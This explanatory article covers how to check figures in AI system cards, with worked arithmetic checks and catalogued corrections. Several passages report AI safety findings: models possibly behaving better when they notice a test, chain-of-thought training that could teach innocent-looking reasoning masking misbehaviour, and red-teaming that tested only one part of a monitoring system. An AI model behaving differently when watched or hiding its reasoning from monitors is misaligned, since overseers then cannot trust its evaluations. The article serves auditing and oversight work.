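# Checking the numbers in AI developers' system cards: errors, recomputation and reproducibility

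## What does a system card report, and what does it mean to check one?

A system card is a report in which the developer of an AI model describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it for dangers, and why the developer decided to release it. Most of these models are large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and, increasingly, work through long tasks without supervision. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its card for GPT-5.6 a "detailed report of the work we did to understand and mitigate" the model's safety risks before deployment. Some developers call such a report a model card.

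The older name, "model card", comes from a 2019 proposal by Mitchell and colleagues for a document to accompany a machine-learning model. Their template had a place for ethical considerations but, as *EvalCards* (2025) points out, no dedicated structure for safety evaluations or risk assessments, which now fill much of a leading developer's card. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that a description of the model alone misses some of the risk, which arises in the whole product, including its data and surrounding software.

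Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated June 9, shows how much system cards have grown. It is 317 pages long. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is the public version, with filters against dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks some of those filters and is available only to a small group of vetted partners. The chapters cover weapons, cyberattacks, child safety, political bias, the model's possible welfare and several dozen capability tests. An appendix lists the web addresses that Anthropic blocked during one exam, presumably to stop the model from looking up the answers.

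That is long even for a system card. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) gathers 22 model and system cards containing roughly 476,000 words. The system cards among them averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest. Other developers came to the practice late. Grok 4.6, which xAI released in August 2026, was the first Grok model with extensive documentation of this kind. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index, now covers 28 models from nine developers, including the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

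### Launch posts, frameworks and risk reports

Developers publish several other documents around a release, and the same figure may appear in more than one of them. One is the launch post, which announces the release to customers. Anthropic's post for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 included a benchmark table, the prices, and a report from the payments company Stripe that the model had compressed months of engineering into days. Anthropic did not explain in the post how anyone measured this. It gave one paragraph to the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) and referred readers to the system card for the rest.

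In a safety framework, which comes before any particular model, a developer states which capabilities would be dangerous enough to require extra protection and what protection it would apply. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. One of Anthropic's thresholds, CB-2, concerns a model that could replace the scarce human experts a well-funded team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon.

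Risk reports are arguments about overall danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes numbered claims, for instance that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and gives the evidence for each. It covers the company's models together, whereas a system card covers one new model and how that model changes the previous assessment. Risk reports use system card results as part of their evidence, so a wrong number in a card can end up in a risk report.

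Developers write their own system cards. For the June card, Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and brought in outside groups for some. Its specialists wrote up their findings, colleagues commented, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on risk. That decision affected which safeguards the model needed. Anthropic treated the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons (its CB-1 threshold), and applied filters and security controls to match. It judged that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It released the public version with new filters that pass advanced biology questions to an older model. OpenAI likewise treated its three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not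 in AI self-improvement, and chose its safeguards accordingly. Company policy, and in some places the law, requires developers to publish some of this reasoning.

### What kinds of number a card holds

To read almost any figure in a system card, you need to know three terms. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The harness is everything around the model during the test, including the software, tools, prompts, and limits on time and computing. A snapshot is one of the many versions of the model that developers save during training.

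All of these affect the score. In one biology test, Anthropic gave the model a set of RNA sequences with measured scores and asked it to predict the scores of others and to design better ones. The harness allowed two hours of tool use and a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A variant allowed 24 hours and two million tokens and supplied eight earlier attempts to learn from, and the results improved on most measures. The snapshot also varied between tests in the same card. The automated tests for CB-1 used an earlier version of the model that lacked the training against harmful answers, while those for CB-2 used the final version. Anthropic expected the two versions to have broadly similar dangerous capabilities, which may well be right, but it did not compare them directly.

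Benchmark scores are the most familiar figures in a system card. For example, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on a set of virology questions that include images, while human experts averaged 0.221.

Rates of bad behaviour look similar but depend on a person or program deciding what counts as bad. Anthropic used its own model to search 886 everyday uses of a near-final version for mistakes that would embarrass a competent employee. It found 41 cases (4.6%) of one type of mistake, stating an unverified guess as fact. OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, Sol. This ratio doesn't show whether the flags were common or rare.

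System cards also report people's opinions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a survey from Anthropic's November card in which 13 of 16 participants in a bacteriophage exercise said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The sample was small, and the participants were guessing about a situation they had not experienced. Anthropic also estimates internally how much AI speeds up its staff. In the June card, it concluded from these estimates that AI was "well short" of doubling the pace of the company's progress, but it withheld most of the figures for competitive reasons.

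A composite index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Anthropic's is the AECI, its version of an index from the research institute Epoch AI. Mythos 5 scored 161.29 (95% interval 157.32 to 165.39). The best snapshot of its predecessor, Mythos Preview, scored 158.91 (156.19 to 162.84). The intervals overlap for most of their length, and they are so wide that the second decimal place means very little.

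Developers draw on all of these to judge whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, but they have no formula for doing so. Anthropic sets a score it considers notable for some individual tests, such as 0.80 on its long virology tasks, but not for CB-2 as a whole. To judge CB-2, it weighed the results of a plant biology exercise against the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement. In the exercise, two of three teams of generalists with access to the model outperformed all three teams that included specialists. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these cards at length, agreed with the decision on CB-2, but wrote of the November card that such assessments are "a function of vibes" and asked what higher number would have crossed the line. His complaint seems fair up to a point, because a reader can argue with such a judgement but cannot recompute it.

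### Five questions about one score

In a hypothetical system card, a developer reports that a new model scored 80% on a benchmark of 250 software-repair tasks, which means it passed 200 of them. The developer describes the benchmark as a measure of how well the model fixes unfamiliar bugs. A reader can ask five separate questions about the 80%, and they require different evidence.

Readers can check a system card's internal consistency, meaning whether its statements agree with each other, just by reading it carefully. If the results table gives 80% and the executive summary gives 82% for the same result, at least one is wrong, though the mismatch doesn't show which. Wording can also be inconsistent. In the version of the June card with corrections dated June 11, Anthropic put alignment risk at "low" in the executive summary and at "very low" in a later section. Both passages describe the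 assessment as unchanged, so the difference is probably loose wording, but someone who read only the summary would see only the higher rating.

*Does it agree with the developer's other documents?* The launch post should also have 80%, and so should the next model's card if it repeats the old score for comparison. If the next card has 76%, someone may have mistyped, or the developer may have fixed a fault in the harness and rerun the test. Anthropic recalculates the AECI for every model whenever it updates the data, so older values shift slightly from card to card by design. A mismatch needs an explanation, but it isn't always an error. Cards also change after publication, so a checker has to note which version a number came from. Anthropic posted its first corrections to the June card within two days, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site carries dated addenda to earlier cards.

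*Can anyone recompute the score from the data?* Recomputation requires item-level results, meaning the outcome of each task and each attempt before any averaging. A checker who has them can count the passes. If a model passes 200 of 250 tasks and the harness crashes on ten others, counting the crashes as failures gives 80%, while leaving them out gives 200 out of 240, or 83.3%. Both scores are defensible, and the printed percentage does not show which rule the developer used. Few outsiders can recompute a score this way. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that gathered 101,843 results for 5,816 models, lists as one of the problems with current reporting that readers cannot trace an aggregate claim to its underlying evidence.

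*Does a new run give the same result?* This is replication, and the answer depends on how much difference chance alone would make. Suppose that the model passes each task independently with probability *p*. The share that it passes out of *n* tasks then has a standard error, the typical distance between the observed share and the true one, of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.8 × 0.2/250) = √0.00064 ≈ 0.025,

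or about 2.5 percentage points. (The true *p* is unknown, so the observed 80% stands in for it.) The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 75% to 85%. Because *n* sits under a square root, halving the error would take four times as many tasks.

A second run also has a standard error. For two independent sets of 250 similar tasks, the standard error of the difference between the scores is √2 times that of a single score, or about 3.6 points, so a second score of 74% would not contradict the first. Scores should vary less when the same 250 tasks are run again. If the model always passes the same 200 and fails the same 50, every run gives exactly 80%. Only tasks that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails can change the score. These calculations don't account for a change of snapshot or harness. Anthropic found that past results on one of its tests, which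 measures how much a model can speed up the training of a smaller one, had varied with the type of processor each run happened to use.

*Does it measure what the developer says it measures?* Psychologists and statisticians call this validity, and a score can lack it even after passing every other check. Suppose the 80% appears consistently throughout the card and the launch post, the item-level results show 200 passes, and an outside laboratory runs the test again and gets 80%. Suppose also that 60 of the 250 bugs were on public websites with their solutions and ended up in the model's training text. The model passes all 60 of those and 140 of the other 190, so its score on unfamiliar bugs is 74%. Repeating the test would not reveal this, because every laboratory would give the same model the same leaked questions.

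Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one long virology task, below the 0.80 mark and below two earlier models. Anthropic examined the answers and concluded that the model had not really lost dangerous ability. The answers were shorter and often skipped small steps that earn credit under the scoring guide. This interpretation makes Anthropic's model look more dangerous than the score does, which is a reason to believe it. But a developer could also explain away an alarming score this way, and a reader without the answers and the scoring guide would have trouble telling a good explanation from a bad one.

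Rates of bad behaviour are also hard to interpret because a model may recognise that it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discussed a finding from the Mythos 5.2 card that, in 43% of transcripts from an automated behavioural audit, readings of the model's internal activity connected its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema found the wording of the result confusing and, more importantly, found little or no estimate of how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, its measured rate of misconduct could be the same in every run and still be lower than the rate in ordinary use.

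### Who does the checking

Individual readers such as Mowshowitz and cheema work mainly from the published pages, so they can compare passages and documents and argue about validity, but can seldom recompute anything. Statisticians test whether the printed figures are arithmetically possible and whether the stated uncertainty is right. Academic groups have mostly looked at what cards leave out, and the lack of a common format slows that work. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined documentation for five leading models and 100 cards from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found 947 different section names, with usage information under 97 different labels.

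Replication needs access to the model. Research institutes such as Epoch AI can test models once they are on sale, and a few organisations get access earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the June model's hacking skills, safeguards and alignment. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran an early snapshot on 38 of its hardest software tasks and received a little additional information from Anthropic. It judged the model roughly in line with the existing trend and probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks. The tasks were too few and too easy to put an upper limit on what the model could do, and METR said a more confident assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

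## What errors have been found inside published system cards?

Most of what outsiders know about errors in system cards comes from the developers' own corrections. Anthropic appears often below because it prints a dated changelog at the front of its cards. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers publish few comparable records, but that is not evidence that their cards are more accurate.

The known errors range from a mistyped model name to a false statement about a model's training data. Sorting them by the part of the document they affect is useful because that largely determines who can find them. Any reader can notice that a chart's label contradicts its title, but hardly anyone outside the company can tell that a grading change described in the text was never applied to the test.

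### Labels and bars

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to a small group of security partners. In a bar chart labeled "Dishonesty rate", Mythos Preview had the highest bar, at 80.0%. Taken literally, the label meant that it was the most dishonest model in the comparison, but Anthropic described it in the same card as the best-aligned model it had ever trained.

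The chart showed results from a false-premises test, which measures whether a model goes along with a question that assumes something untrue. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the card, treats the 80.0% as an honesty rate, with 76.0% for the older Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Haiku 4.5. That reading is almost certainly right, because under the printed label Haiku, the smallest of the three, would be the most honest by a wide margin. It also fits the results of a neighbouring test, MASK, which measures whether pressure can make a model assert things it believes to be false. Mythos Preview scored 95.4% for honesty on MASK, and Opus 4.6 scored 90.3%.

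A reader noticed the label, uploaded the whole PDF to Claude and asked Opus 4.6 whether there were any issues with the plots. The model flagged this chart first, and also flagged one two pages later. The second chart's label implied that Mythos Preview hallucinated (made things up) far more than the other models, but its title and the surrounding text implied the opposite. The reader suspected a labelling mistake in both cases but suggested that Anthropic also check the code behind the charts. This was sensible, because a reversed label and reversed data can look the same on the page.

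It is unclear whether Anthropic fixed the charts. It published four corrections the day after the card came out, but none were to the charts. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a page on a third-party wiki, dates a further round of corrections to April 14 but doesn't list what changed. The labels probably didn't affect Anthropic's own decisions, since the people who ran the tests would have known whether higher or lower scores were better. But the labels could mislead people who see the charts on their own, and later AI models that learn from them.

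OpenAI made a more public mistake in its GPT-5 livestream on August 7, 2025, when it showed two charts with bars that didn't match their numbers. The first compared scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. GPT-5 without extended reasoning scored 52.8%, but its bar was taller than the one for the older model o3, which scored 69.1%. The o3 bar was the same height as the one for GPT-4o, which scored 30.8%. The second chart showed rates of deception in coding tasks. GPT-5's rate was 50.0%, but its bar was shorter than the one for o3, whose rate was 47.4%.

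The first chart had correct numbers but incorrectly drawn bars. The second showed the wrong number for the deception rate. OpenAI's written launch post gave 16.5%, so the short bar may well have been correct. Viewers noticed almost at once, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "mega chart screwup" the same day and pointed to the correct versions on the company's blog. The charts were part of a presentation, not the system card, so no release decision depended on them. But deception is a safety result, and anyone who watched only the livestream saw a rate three times the real one.

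### The wrong model or the wrong source

One of the four corrections to the Mythos Preview card removed a quotation from Anthropic's anecdotes about the model's character, because the words came from Opus 4.6. No safety conclusion depended on the quotation. An outside checker could not have found the error without the original transcript, since nothing on the page looks wrong.

In the same round, Anthropic corrected its account of the findings of Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation that had assessed the model's welfare. The first version of the card did not match the latest version of Eleos's report. At least one outsider, Eleos, could check this text.

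Two days after publishing its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections, which covered two coding tests and one test of office automation. The two models are nearly identical, and Anthropic reported broadly comparable scores for them except where Fable 5's filters redirected requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Readers therefore need to know which model was tested to interpret a low score.

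### How the developer ran the test

Some corrections change the description of how a test was run but not the score. In the card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic first wrote that one of its multi-agent tests, in which several copies of a model share the work, had "a 1M token limit", but the budget was actually unlimited. A laboratory that tried to reproduce the result from the original description would have stopped its models too early, and might have blamed the lower score on Anthropic or on chance.

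The Fable 5 card had a similar mistake about BenchCAD, one of its tests involving images. Anthropic had described a grading change that it had not yet made when it ran the tests behind the published scores. The correction misplaces the passage in section 8.15.4, which is about multi-agent tests, while the contents list puts BenchCAD in 8.16.4. Both mistakes concerned ordinary capability tests, and there is no sign that a safety conclusion depended on either.

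A correction to the Opus 4.5 card made more difference, because it removed a false assurance that the model had not seen the puzzles it was tested on. The test, ARC-AGI-1, is a collection of abstract puzzles, some public and some "semi-private", to which the foundation behind the test restricts access. Anthropic originally charted the model's scores on the public test set and stated that it had trained the model only on the public training set. In fact, it had trained the model on a reshuffled mixture of both public sets, so the model could already have seen some of the test puzzles. Anthropic replaced the chart with scores from the semi-private set, which it had not used in training. This correction also concerned a capability result, and Anthropic relied on other tests and a survey of 18 staff to judge whether the model could automate research work.

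Sometimes a developer reports a score accurately and later finds that the scoring was too generous. After improving its methods for detecting cheating, Anthropic lowered Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, from 83.97% to 83.73%. It had found three more questions that the model solved in an unintended way, and marked them wrong without rerunning them. Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent setup. For the multi-agent version, it found 11 such questions, blocked the pages with leaked answers and reran them. The model still got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Both drops amount to three of the benchmark's 1,266 questions, which is at least consistent with Anthropic's explanation.

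### Statements about training

Another entry in the Opus 4.5 changelog fills a gap without changing any earlier claim. It concerns the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. If a developer rewards or penalises that text during training, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning regardless of what it then does, which makes the text less useful for spotting misbehaviour. Anthropic had clarified its practice for two earlier models but not in the Opus 4.5 card, and at least one reader publicly noted the omission. In December 2025 Anthropic added a paragraph saying that it had continued to avoid training on the chain of thought.

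Later disclosures show how hard it is to check a statement like this. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* collects several of them. A technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward function, the program that scores the model in training, in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.6 also had a separate, much smaller one. Opus 4's chain of thought was exposed too, apparently because the company had not decided whether it wanted to avoid this. Opus 4.5 is not on the list, so the added paragraph may well be true. But a company can sincerely describe its practice and be wrong about what its software did, and readers could not detect the mistake from the published card.

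The post argues that Anthropic could have caught the larger error by inspecting about 100 random samples of what the reward function received. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones are all clean is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The smaller error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it.

Readers of the post disagreed about whether the larger error did any harm. The error affected only office work, computer use and some science problems. One commenter argued that only success at the task should have counted in those areas, so the reasoning could not have affected the reward. Another replied that a grader might easily mark a model down for writing that it intended to cheat. The second view seems more plausible where another model does the grading, but the published facts aren't enough to decide. According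 to the post, Anthropic's risk report did not rely heavily on the chain of thought, so the damage to its safety conclusions was limited.

### Conclusions and commitments

The most important sentence with a known error is in the Fable 5 card's summary, which put alignment risk at "low". On June 25 Anthropic changed this to "very low" to match the body of the card, and later documents show that it treats the two phrases as separate levels. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment to "low rather than very low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Without the June correction, someone comparing only the summaries would have seen no change between the two cards.

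The mistake misreported a safety conclusion by overstating the risk, but it did not change the conclusion itself, because Anthropic based its decision on the full assessment. The error remained after a first round of corrections on June 11. The card's alignment chapter includes a section headed "Claude's review of this assessment", but the faulty sentence was outside that chapter.

The separate risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), contained an error in the other direction. Its first version gave the impression that red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard) had covered the whole system for monitoring the model, when testers had attacked only one key component. This bears more directly on safety than anything else in the changelogs, since a monitoring system can fail at a part that nobody attacked. Anthropic corrected the description and listed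 no change to its overall conclusion. The correction doesn't show how much the report's argument depended on the monitoring system.

Developers can also misquote their own promises. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic committed to writing sabotage risk reports for future frontier models that "clearly exceed" Opus 4.5's capabilities. In the next card, it restated this as a promise about "all future models exceeding" those capabilities. Anthropic then corrected the wording to "all future frontier models" to match the original, but still left out "clearly". That word gives the company more room to decide that a borderline model doesn't need a report. Anthropic did write a report for the new model.

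Other disputed passages never appear in a changelog. Before the Opus 4.8 card came out, Anthropic rewrote its CB-2 threshold to consider whether a model could replace scarce experts. The old threshold depended only on whether a model could "significantly help" certain threat actors. Anthropic called the change a clarification and said that its earlier arguments would hold under either wording. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross and that the policy itself calls the change a revision. It does seem to be a revision, since a model could help a great deal without replacing an expert. Anthropic's only logged correction to the card in the week after its release was the one about the token limit.

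### Who finds the errors, and how fast

| Error | Who noticed | Time to correction | Bearing on safety conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 launch charts | Viewers | Same day | None on the release; one safety figure was wrong |
| Opus 4.5, ARC-AGI-1 chart and training data | Not stated | Day of launch | None apparent |
| Opus 4.5, missing statement on chain of thought | At least one reader | 11 days | Affects trust in the model's written reasoning |
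| Mythos Preview, honesty and hallucination labels | A reader and Opus 4.6 | Unknown | None apparent |
| Mythos Preview, misattributed quotation | Not stated | 1 day | None |
| Mythos Preview risk report, extent of red-teaming | Not stated | 3 days | Overstated the testing of a safeguard |
| Opus 4.8, token limit | Not stated | 6 days | None apparent |
| Fable 5, BenchCAD grading | Not stated | 16 days | None apparent |
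| Fable 5, "low" for "very low" | Not stated | 16 days | Misreported the conclusion itself |

Anthropic's changelogs give dates but almost never identify who found the mistake, so it is impossible to tell how much outside readers contribute. The correction times also make the record look better than it is, because they exclude errors that nobody has noticed.

Two outside summaries, *Claude Mythos Preview* and *Claude Opus 4.6*, also disagree about the scores that the Mythos Preview card gave for Opus 4.6. The first lists 66.2% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad and 84.7% on a test of reading scientific charts, while the second lists 42.3% and 78.9%. One summary may have copied the scores incorrectly, but two discrepancies for one model make it more likely that the summaries used different versions of the card or that the card gave results from different setups. Someone would need to compare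 dated copies of the card to tell whether Anthropic made an error.

### Why a count of corrections is misleading

The Fable 5 changelog has ten entries and the Opus 4.8 changelog has one. These counts are a poor guide to the cards' relative accuracy, because Fable 5's entries include a switch to American spelling, a repaired link and a rewritten description of some safeguards that Anthropic changed after the launch.

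Comparisons between companies are worse. The number of corrections that a developer logs is roughly

*N* × *e* × *d* × *r*,

where *N* is the number of checkable statements it publishes, *e* is the share that are wrong, *d* is the share of those errors that someone notices, and *r* is the share of noticed errors that the developer corrects openly. Only *e* measures accuracy.

Suppose one developer publishes 2,000 checkable statements, of which 1% are wrong. People notice 10 of the 20 errors, and the developer logs a correction for each. A second developer publishes 400 checkable statements, of which 3% are wrong. People notice 3 of the 12 errors, and the developer logs one correction and fixes the other two without logging them. The second developer has logged a tenth as many corrections as the first, even though its error rate is three times as high.

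Publishing more detail raises *d* as well as *N*. A result given in a table, a chart and a sentence can be inconsistent in a way that a single figure can't. Anthropic's cards were the longest in the collection by Campsie and colleagues, so it would likely have more logged errors than its competitors even if it were equally careful. If journalists or regulators ranked developers by corrections, the easiest way for developers to improve their rank would be to publish less or to edit without saying so. The reader who reported the honesty charts had a similar concern and asked Anthropic not to respond by publishing less.

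The errors people find are also unrepresentative of the errors that exist. An 80% "dishonesty rate" stands out because it contradicts the rest of the document. If the honesty rate had been 70% and someone had typed 80%, the number would have seemed plausible and probably nobody would have questioned it. Errors that make a model look better may therefore go unnoticed for longer than errors that make it look worse.

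A fairer comparison would check the same number of randomly chosen statements from each developer's cards against the underlying records, but outsiders rarely have access to those. Using only the published pages, two people can estimate how many errors a card contains by reading it separately and comparing what they find. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reader caught half of the first reader's errors, so perhaps that reader catches half of all errors, which would put the total at about 20. Together they have found 16, leaving about four. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from repeated trapping. It assumes that the readers work independently and that all errors are equally easy to see. In practice, both readers will tend to find the obvious errors, which makes the estimate too low. This problem would be especially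 bad with two copies of the same AI model. The estimate also leaves out errors like the misattributed quotation, which neither reader could find by reading the card.

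## What can be tested from the printed numbers alone?

The numbers in a report constrain one another. For example, a percentage must come from a whole number of successes, and the parts of a total must add up to it. Researchers who study errors in psychology and medicine have turned such constraints into standard checks that don't require the underlying data. A reader can apply most of these checks to a system card with a calculator, but they work well only when the developer states how many trials it ran and how it scored them.

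### Checks from psychology

The best-known check is GRIM, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means, which Nick Brown and James Heathers devised for psychology papers. Suppose 25 people each rate a product from 1 to 7, and a paper gives their average rating as 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 86 gives an average of 3.44 and a total of 87 gives 3.48, so 3.47 is impossible. Of the 71 papers Brown and Heathers could test this way, 36 (51%) contained at least one impossible mean.

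Jordan Anaya extended the idea to standard deviations, which measure how spread out the data are. Anaya's test, GRIMMER, has two conditions. As scrutiny's *GRIMMER basics*, a guide to software that runs the test, explains, the mean must pass GRIM, and some set of whole numbers with a permitted total must produce the standard deviation. For *n* ratings with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the squares of the ratings add up to

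(*n* − 1)*s*² + *nm*²,

which must also be a whole number. If ten ratings have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.20, the formula gives 135.46. Rounding in the standard deviation could put the true figure anywhere from 135.35 to 135.57, but there is no whole number in that range, so the standard deviation is wrong. (1.18 would be possible.) GRIMMER's best-known results come from an investigation of one food researcher, Brian Wansink, and not from a survey of journals, so they don't show how common such errors are.

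Both tests assume that the data are whole numbers. An average age can fail GRIM if the researchers recorded ages in years and months, and an average rating can fail if each person gave several ratings. A failure is a reason to ask how the researchers collected the data.

Another check, the program statcheck, recomputes p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Psychologists usually report it with a test statistic and its degrees of freedom (a number related to the sample size), and the p-value can be calculated from those two. The program finds all three in the text and flags any p-value that differs from the recomputed one by more than rounding can explain.

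In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight journals. It found results it could read in 16,695 of them. Of those articles, 49.6% had at least one inconsistent p-value, and 12.9% had at least one inconsistency that changed whether a result was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The rates per p-value were much lower, at 9.7% and 1.4%, because an article with many p-values has more chances to contain an error.

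Errors that changed whether a result was significant were more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among those reported as nonsignificant (0.97%). Nuijten and colleagues could not tell why, but one possible reason they suggest is that researchers are less likely to double-check results they expected. AI developers may well be less likely to double-check flattering scores.

In a comparison with 49 articles that people had checked by hand, the program read only 67.5% of the results, mostly because it skips tables and anything in an unusual format. It also wrongly reported errors when authors had adjusted their p-values to account for running many tests.

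System cards seldom contain p-values, so statcheck can rarely check them. But similar checks exist for the scores of classifiers, programs that sort things into two groups, such as a filter that decides whether to block a request. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) covers 20 such scores. The software paper *mlscorecheck* (2023) gives an example with 100 positive and 1,000 negative cases. If a classifier gets 81 of the positives and 850 of the negatives right, its accuracy is 931 out of 1,100, or 0.8464. A printed accuracy of 0.8474 would be impossible, because 932 correct answers give 0.8473 and 933 give 0.8482.

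### A Firefox test with 250 trials

This kind of arithmetic works well on an Anthropic cybersecurity test that measures whether a model can turn known bugs in an old version of Firefox into working attacks. According to the Mythos Preview card, the model gets 50 categories of crash and makes five attempts starting from each, for 250 trials in total. Each trial is worth 100/250 = 0.4%, so any success rate over the whole test must be a multiple of 0.4%.

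*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model produced 181 working exploits. That is 72.4% of 250, a possible rate because it corresponds to a whole number of successes. A rate of 72.5% would be impossible because it would require 181.25 successes.

Anthropic used the same test in the Opus 4.8 card and again gave the number of trials as 250. All of the nonzero rates it printed for runs without safeguards convert to whole numbers:

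| Model | Working exploit | Working exploit or partial control |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.8% = 22 trials | 68.8% = 172 trials |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.2% = 3 trials | 35.2% = 88 trials |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 8.8% = 22 trials |
| Mythos Preview (new run) | 70.8% = 177 trials | 86.8% = 217 trials |

This is decent evidence against random typing errors. Only a quarter of percentages with one decimal place are multiples of 0.4, so a random wrong number would fail the check three times out of four. Typing 72.8% for 72.4% would still pass, because both are multiples of 0.4.

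Anthropic wrote in the text that Opus 4.8 produced a working exploit for 8.8% "of targets". That wording must be wrong, because 8.8% of the 50 crash categories is 4.4, and the number of targets has to be whole. The chart's caption correctly refers to trials.

A checker who overlooked half points could wrongly flag a correct score on the same test. The graders gave half a point for partial control, which Mythos Preview achieved in 29 further trials of the original run. Its average score was therefore (181 + 14.5)/250 = 78.2%. This is correct even though it is not a multiple of 0.4%, because half points let the average move in steps of 0.2%.

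GRIM catches fewer errors as the number of trials grows. With 1,000 trials or more, any percentage reported to one decimal place is possible. CyberGym, another benchmark in the Opus 4.8 card, has 1,507 tasks, so GRIM could not catch a typing error in the model's score of 78.8%, which could mean either 1,187 or 1,188 successes.

A percentage is also hard to check when the number of trials is only approximate. For a test based on OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for finding bugs in open-source software, Anthropic gave the number of targets as "~830" and stated that Opus 4.8 scored nothing on 61.5% of them. With exactly 830 targets, that percentage would be impossible, because 510 of them would be 61.4% and 511 would be 61.6%. But 510 out of 829 is 61.5%, so the figure is probably fine, though the check can't confirm it.

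Averages over unequal groups cause a similar problem. Suppose a developer splits a benchmark's 250 tasks into groups of 30 and 220 and averages the two pass rates. The result can be almost any multiple of 1/1,320, or about 0.08%, so nearly every printed value is possible. A checker who knows the group sizes and the averaging rule can search for combinations that fit, as the 2023 consistency tests do for four common scores. Without those details, a correct average may look impossible. The Opus 4.8 card's main results on harmful requests are averages over runs with and without extended thinking, and the table doesn't give the number of prompts, so GRIM can't check them.

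### Totals, rankings and error bars

Other checks work at any sample size. The simplest is to see whether the results add up to 100%. On the OSS-Fuzz test, Anthropic reported some of Mythos Preview's results as percentages and others as counts. The model scored 0 on 23.3% of targets, 0.2 on 45.6% and 0.4 on 28.3%, and it reached higher scores on 7, 4 and 12 targets. The percentages add up to 97.2%, and the remaining 23 targets are about 2.8% of the 830 targets, which brings the total to 100%.

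A reader can check a ranking by sorting the scores and comparing the order with the text. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.8's rate of harmless responses to harmful requests, for customers who connect to the model directly, had improved by "over half a point" on Opus 4.7. This is correct, since the table gives 97.98% and 97.43%, a difference of 0.55 points. Sorting the column also shows that the older Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than both, at 98.18%, which Anthropic didn't mention in that sentence.

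The next table in the card shows how often each model refused harmless requests, so lower numbers are better. But according to its caption, bold type marks the highest rate of harmless responses. Someone probably copied this wording from the previous table, where it belongs. The mistake is small, but a reader who trusted the caption could conclude that the model with the most needless refusals had done best.

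Comparing tables can reveal errors even in careful work. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares two fictional models, using scores it says are made up, on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. One model scores 83.6%. The other scores 87.7% in the first table and 86.7% in the second. The first table also gives the difference as −3.1 points, which fits 86.7%, so 87.7% is the typo. None of these scores is possible if each model attempts each problem once. For example, 83.6% is impossible because 137 correct answers give 83.5% and 138 give 84.1%.

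Readers can also recompute error bars. The standard error of a pass rate depends only on the rate and the number of independent trials, so any two of the score, the number of trials and the error bar determine the third. For a score of 83.6% on 164 problems, the usual formula gives a standard error of 2.9 points, but Miller's table of invented results lists 3.2.

When a developer leaves out the number of trials, a reader can try to calculate it from the error bar, but only if it is clear what the error bar means. Opus 4.8's score of 97.98% has an error bar of ±0.11 points. If that is one standard error, the formula gives about 16,000 independent trials. If it is half the width of a 95% interval, the formula gives about 63,000. The table doesn't specify which it is. Stating what error bars mean is an item on the author checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which *Learning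 the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces.

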